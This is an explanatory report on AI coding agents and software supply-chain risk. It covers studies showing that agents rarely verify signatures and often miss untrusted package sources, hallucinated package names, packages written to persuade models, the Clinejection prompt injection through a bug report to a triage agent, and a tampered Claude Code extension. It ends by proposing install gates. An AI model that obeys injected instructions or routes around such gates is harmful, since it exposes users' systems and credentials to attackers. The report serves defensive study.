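| GPT-5.6 Sol (supplement) | 72 | 0 | 0 | $0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | 50 | 0 | 0 | $1.00 |

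In the main study, assistants opened a signal in 9 of 1,920 trials, or 0.5%. This overstates the rate of checking before installation, because in three of the nine the assistant ran out of turns or produced unreadable output before installing anything. The registered rules still counted those three. No assistant in any trial ran a command that would check a signature or an attestation.

Adding signals made no measurable difference. Assistants opened a signal in 8 of the 1,344 trials where Shan had added them and in none of the 384 control trials. When Shan shuffled the labels at random within each project, a difference at least this large appeared about half the time (p = 0.50). The rate was highest for attestations, at 4 of 192 trials, and zero for the copies with all four signals, but there were too few positive trials to rank them.

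The wrong-issuer copies imitated a hijacked release. Assistants opened the wrong-issuer signature in one of 192 trials and the valid signature in two. They never opened the wrong-issuer attestation, and they opened the valid one in four trials. These results don't show whether an assistant would notice a wrong issuer name, because none got as far as checking one.

### What the costs and the setting leave open

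The supplement was meant to cover 216 trials on more capable models. It stopped at 194, when spending on hosted models reached $100.59 against a limit of $100. Half of that money was spent on Fable 5.

The data can't really support Shan's conclusion that "price did not buy verification", which is based on the most expensive model opening nothing. The supplement used only the control copies and the copies with all four signals, and Sonnet 5 also opened nothing in 108 trials on those copies. A model that opened signals at Sonnet's overall rate of 2.5% would still have a 28% chance of opening none in 50 trials.

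Shan also divides Sonnet's total cost by its nine positive trials to get $4.11 per positive trial. That is what it costs to wait for an assistant to open a file by itself, whereas an ordinary program can check a digest and a signature for almost nothing.

The study is a single-author preprint covering six projects. At least seven of the nine positive trials came from one project, `faasm`. It lacks the usual Python package metadata, so assistants may have explored it more. Shan created all the added signatures under an identity set up for the study.

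The assistants also had little reason to check in this setting. They installed from a local copy without a network connection, so they couldn't look anything up in a transparency log. The signature covered an archive of the source code, but an assistant could install straight from the project folder, in which case checking the signature would have done little to verify the files it was using. A user who hands over a folder and asks the assistant to install it has arguably vouched for it already. Assistants might check more often when they fetch a package from npm, and somebody should repeat the test there.

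### Noticing an attack

An assistant that ignores signs of a good package might still notice a bad one. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) put 12 kinds of trap into the setup instructions of Python projects and asked agents to set the projects up. They tested nine combinations of four harnesses and seven models. An agent passed only if it avoided or flagged the trap before installing anything. The table gives some of the results.

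| Trap | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | GPT-5.5, Codex | Cursor, automatic model choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 30/30 | 29/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
| Plausible variant, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 30/30 | 19/30 | 29/30 | 2/30 |
| Untrusted package server on the internet | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Extra package server hidden in the list of dependencies | 10/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
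| Version with a publicly known flaw | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

Most agents caught misspelled package names but didn't notice when a package came from a bad source. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this is because models have read many warnings about misspelled packages, while the setting that adds a package server is routine in company projects. Missing a bad source is worrying because provenance is about where software comes from.

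The harness made a large difference. Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted server on the local machine in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. With Sonnet 4.6 and a server on the internet, the result was reversed, with 0 of 10 caught in Claude Code and 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI. Shan found no harness effect, but Shan's two harnesses differed only in an approval step that approved every request, and the behaviour being measured was so rare that a harness had little to change.

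When Opus did refuse the local server, it had downloaded and unpacked the package without installing it, and found code that collected secrets. This method checks the package's content, so it works only if the harmful code is recognisable.

Instructions helped only with the specific danger they mentioned. Prompts about sources raised detection of the hidden server from 0% to 93% across three Codex models but didn't help with the vulnerable version. With a prompt about versions, Sonnet refused one such version 10 times out of 10, up from 2 out of 10. In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all 10 runs. It identified the package every time when the user later asked for a security review, but the malicious code had already run by then.

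These models are no longer the newest, and Bagmar and Saraf did not compare them with people, who also miss bad sources. None of the four harnesses automatically checked names, sources or versions.

### Names that models invent

A model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker registers that name, the next developer or agent who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code.

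In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues analyzed 576,000 code samples from 16 models. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names appeared in all ten repetitions. An attacker can therefore collect likely names by asking the models common coding questions.

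Newer results are mixed. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, cite an August 2026 study of seven defences. In that study, letting the model look up reference material reduced invented names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. In a control by Bagmar and Saraf, all seven models correctly worked out that a project needed the package Celery, although the project's documentation never named it. This was an easy test because Celery is well known.

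In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido reported a case involving a more obscure name, `react-codeshift`. A set of AI-written instruction files told coding agents to run a package of that name, which didn't exist. The name looks like a blend of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Other projects had copied the files, and the name had reached 237 repositories. Eriksen registered it before an attacker could, then saw agents trying to download it. Once an invented name is in an instruction file, every agent that uses the file is told to run that package, even if the agent's own model would never have invented the name.

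### Packages written to attract models

Attackers can also publish a real package and make it attractive to a model. ReversingLabs, a software security company, named one such campaign PromptMink and linked it to North Korean hackers. The packages offered tools for cryptocurrency developers, with detailed documentation that seemed designed to persuade language models as well as people. The packages that developers chose looked harmless, but they depended on other packages that contained the malicious code. According to ReversingLabs, a commit co-written by Claude added one of the malicious packages to an AI trading agent in February 2026.

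A misspelling check finds nothing here because the name is correct. The package may also have valid provenance, but an agent choosing it for the first time has no expected repository to compare that provenance with.

### An agent inside the build system

The February 2026 attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant, started with an AI agent that the project used on GitHub to sort incoming bug reports, not to install software. Anyone could file a report, and the agent that read it had permission to run commands.

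*Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains how a stranger could write a report that the agent would treat as instructions, use it to run code in the build system, and from there reach the credentials for publishing Cline. The last step used a shared build cache, as the TanStack attack did three months later. Khan published on 9 February. Cline quickly removed the agent but missed a publishing credential when it replaced the exposed ones.

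On 17 February, somebody used that credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. An added install script put OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. The version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. OpenClaw isn't malware, so the damage was limited, but the script could have installed anything.

### The false Claude Code extension

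According to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, Cursor's marketplace offered an altered version of Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding assistant extension, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October 2026. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) identifies two malicious versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. Both used the official name `Anthropic.claude-code`, so users could not have detected the tampering by checking the name.

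Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an analysis by the security firm Phorion. An attacker had inserted code before what looked like the normal extension, and it ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. The code tried to give the attacker lasting remote access and sent back the names, but not the values, of settings that looked like passwords or keys. Cursor said an essential step failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

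The accounts differ on where the extension appeared. Phorion found it on Open VSX, a public marketplace used by several editors, while Cursor's notice is about its own marketplace. Cursor replaced its access keys and rebuilt the marketplace. Mynavi News also reports that Microsoft found no sign of malicious versions in its own marketplace or on npm, and that Anthropic told Microsoft its systems had not been breached.

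TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* (2026) reports that 77 imitations of real extensions appeared on Open VSX between 26 July and 1 August, all sending data to the same domain.

### A gate between the agent and the registry

Shan concludes that verification belongs in the harness, and the evidence from both studies supports this. An install gate is an ordinary program that examines each package before any of its code runs and blocks it if a rule fails. For `mailtidy`, the company's rules might look like this:

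```
package:      mailtidy
registry:     npm only
repository:   ana/mailtidy, with its permanent number
workflow:     release.yml, version tags only
digest:       the one approved for version 2.1.0
minimum age:  3 days
scripts:      off during installation
```

With expected provenance, the gate compares the source and workflow automatically. It sends any package with no entry in the rules to a person, which covers invented names and PromptMink but also creates most of the work.

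A **pinned digest** makes the gate accept only the exact file that the company approved, so it also blocks an unexpected update.

The **waiting period** works like the one-day rule in Santos-Grueiro's study, but it also delays security fixes. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends a short review window with a faster process for urgent, verified patches.

**Disabled install scripts** have been npm's default since version 12. A few packages need their scripts, so the company has to allow those individually.

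**Narrow credentials** limit the damage if everything else fails. An agent that updates dependencies doesn't need the password for the customer database, and one that sorts bug reports from strangers shouldn't have access to a publishing credential.

Existing gates cover parts of this list. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a gate of about 400 lines for Claude Code that checks names, sources and known flaws before `pip install` runs. It caught 10 of the 11 traps in their test, and its name and source checks flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. However, they had built it with those traps in mind. It also checks only the `pip install` command, so an agent can bypass it by installing packages another way. A company can prevent this by putting the gate on its own package server and blocking direct access to the public registries. The agent must also be unable to edit the gate's rules.

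Sharma and colleagues built YUL, which blocks an agent from adding a dependency that doesn't exist or isn't the newest release. Without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With it, the agents corrected the version in 93% and 96% of such runs, respectively.

YUL's rule conflicts with a waiting period. If the newest release is malicious, YUL directs the agent to it until the registry removes it. A company that wants both should set the gate to require the newest release that is at least three days old, with an exception for security fixes. YUL's other check stops working once an attacker registers an invented name, because the package then exists.

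DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's messages as an attack because the harness didn't identify their source. In one run, it rejected the suggested version as nonexistent. Suspicion of unidentified messages is sensible in an agent, and it is a good reason to let the gate block the installation regardless of the model's response.

### Cline and the extension at the gate

The table applies these rules to two of the attacks. The entries are inferred from how the attacks worked, and the second column assumes that the gate also controls editor extensions.

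| Rule | Cline 2.3.0 | False Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|
| Expected provenance | Stops it, if the company accepts only releases from Cline's own workflow | Stops it only if the real extension has a signed record to compare |
| Pinned digest | Stops it, unless somebody approves the new version | Stops it, unless somebody approves the new version |
| Three-day wait | Stops it, since the version lasted about 8 hours | Stops it, since the versions lasted about 11 hours |
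| Install scripts off | Stops it, because the script did the harm | No help, because the code ran when the editor loaded it |
| Narrow credentials | Limits what an unwanted agent can reach | Limits what the attacker can reach afterwards |

Several of the gate's checks would each have stopped Cline. A gate that covers only npm and PyPI would not have checked the extension, because editors download extensions from a separate marketplace and often update them automatically. The company would have to switch off automatic updates and distribute approved extensions itself.

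PromptMink is harder for the gate to stop than either of these. The attackers used their own packages, so they didn't need to steal or forge anything, and a patient attacker can wait until a package passes any minimum age. Disabling install scripts doesn't help if the malicious code runs only when the program uses it. That leaves the rule that a person approves every new package, but that person may be reading the same persuasive documentation that convinced the agent.
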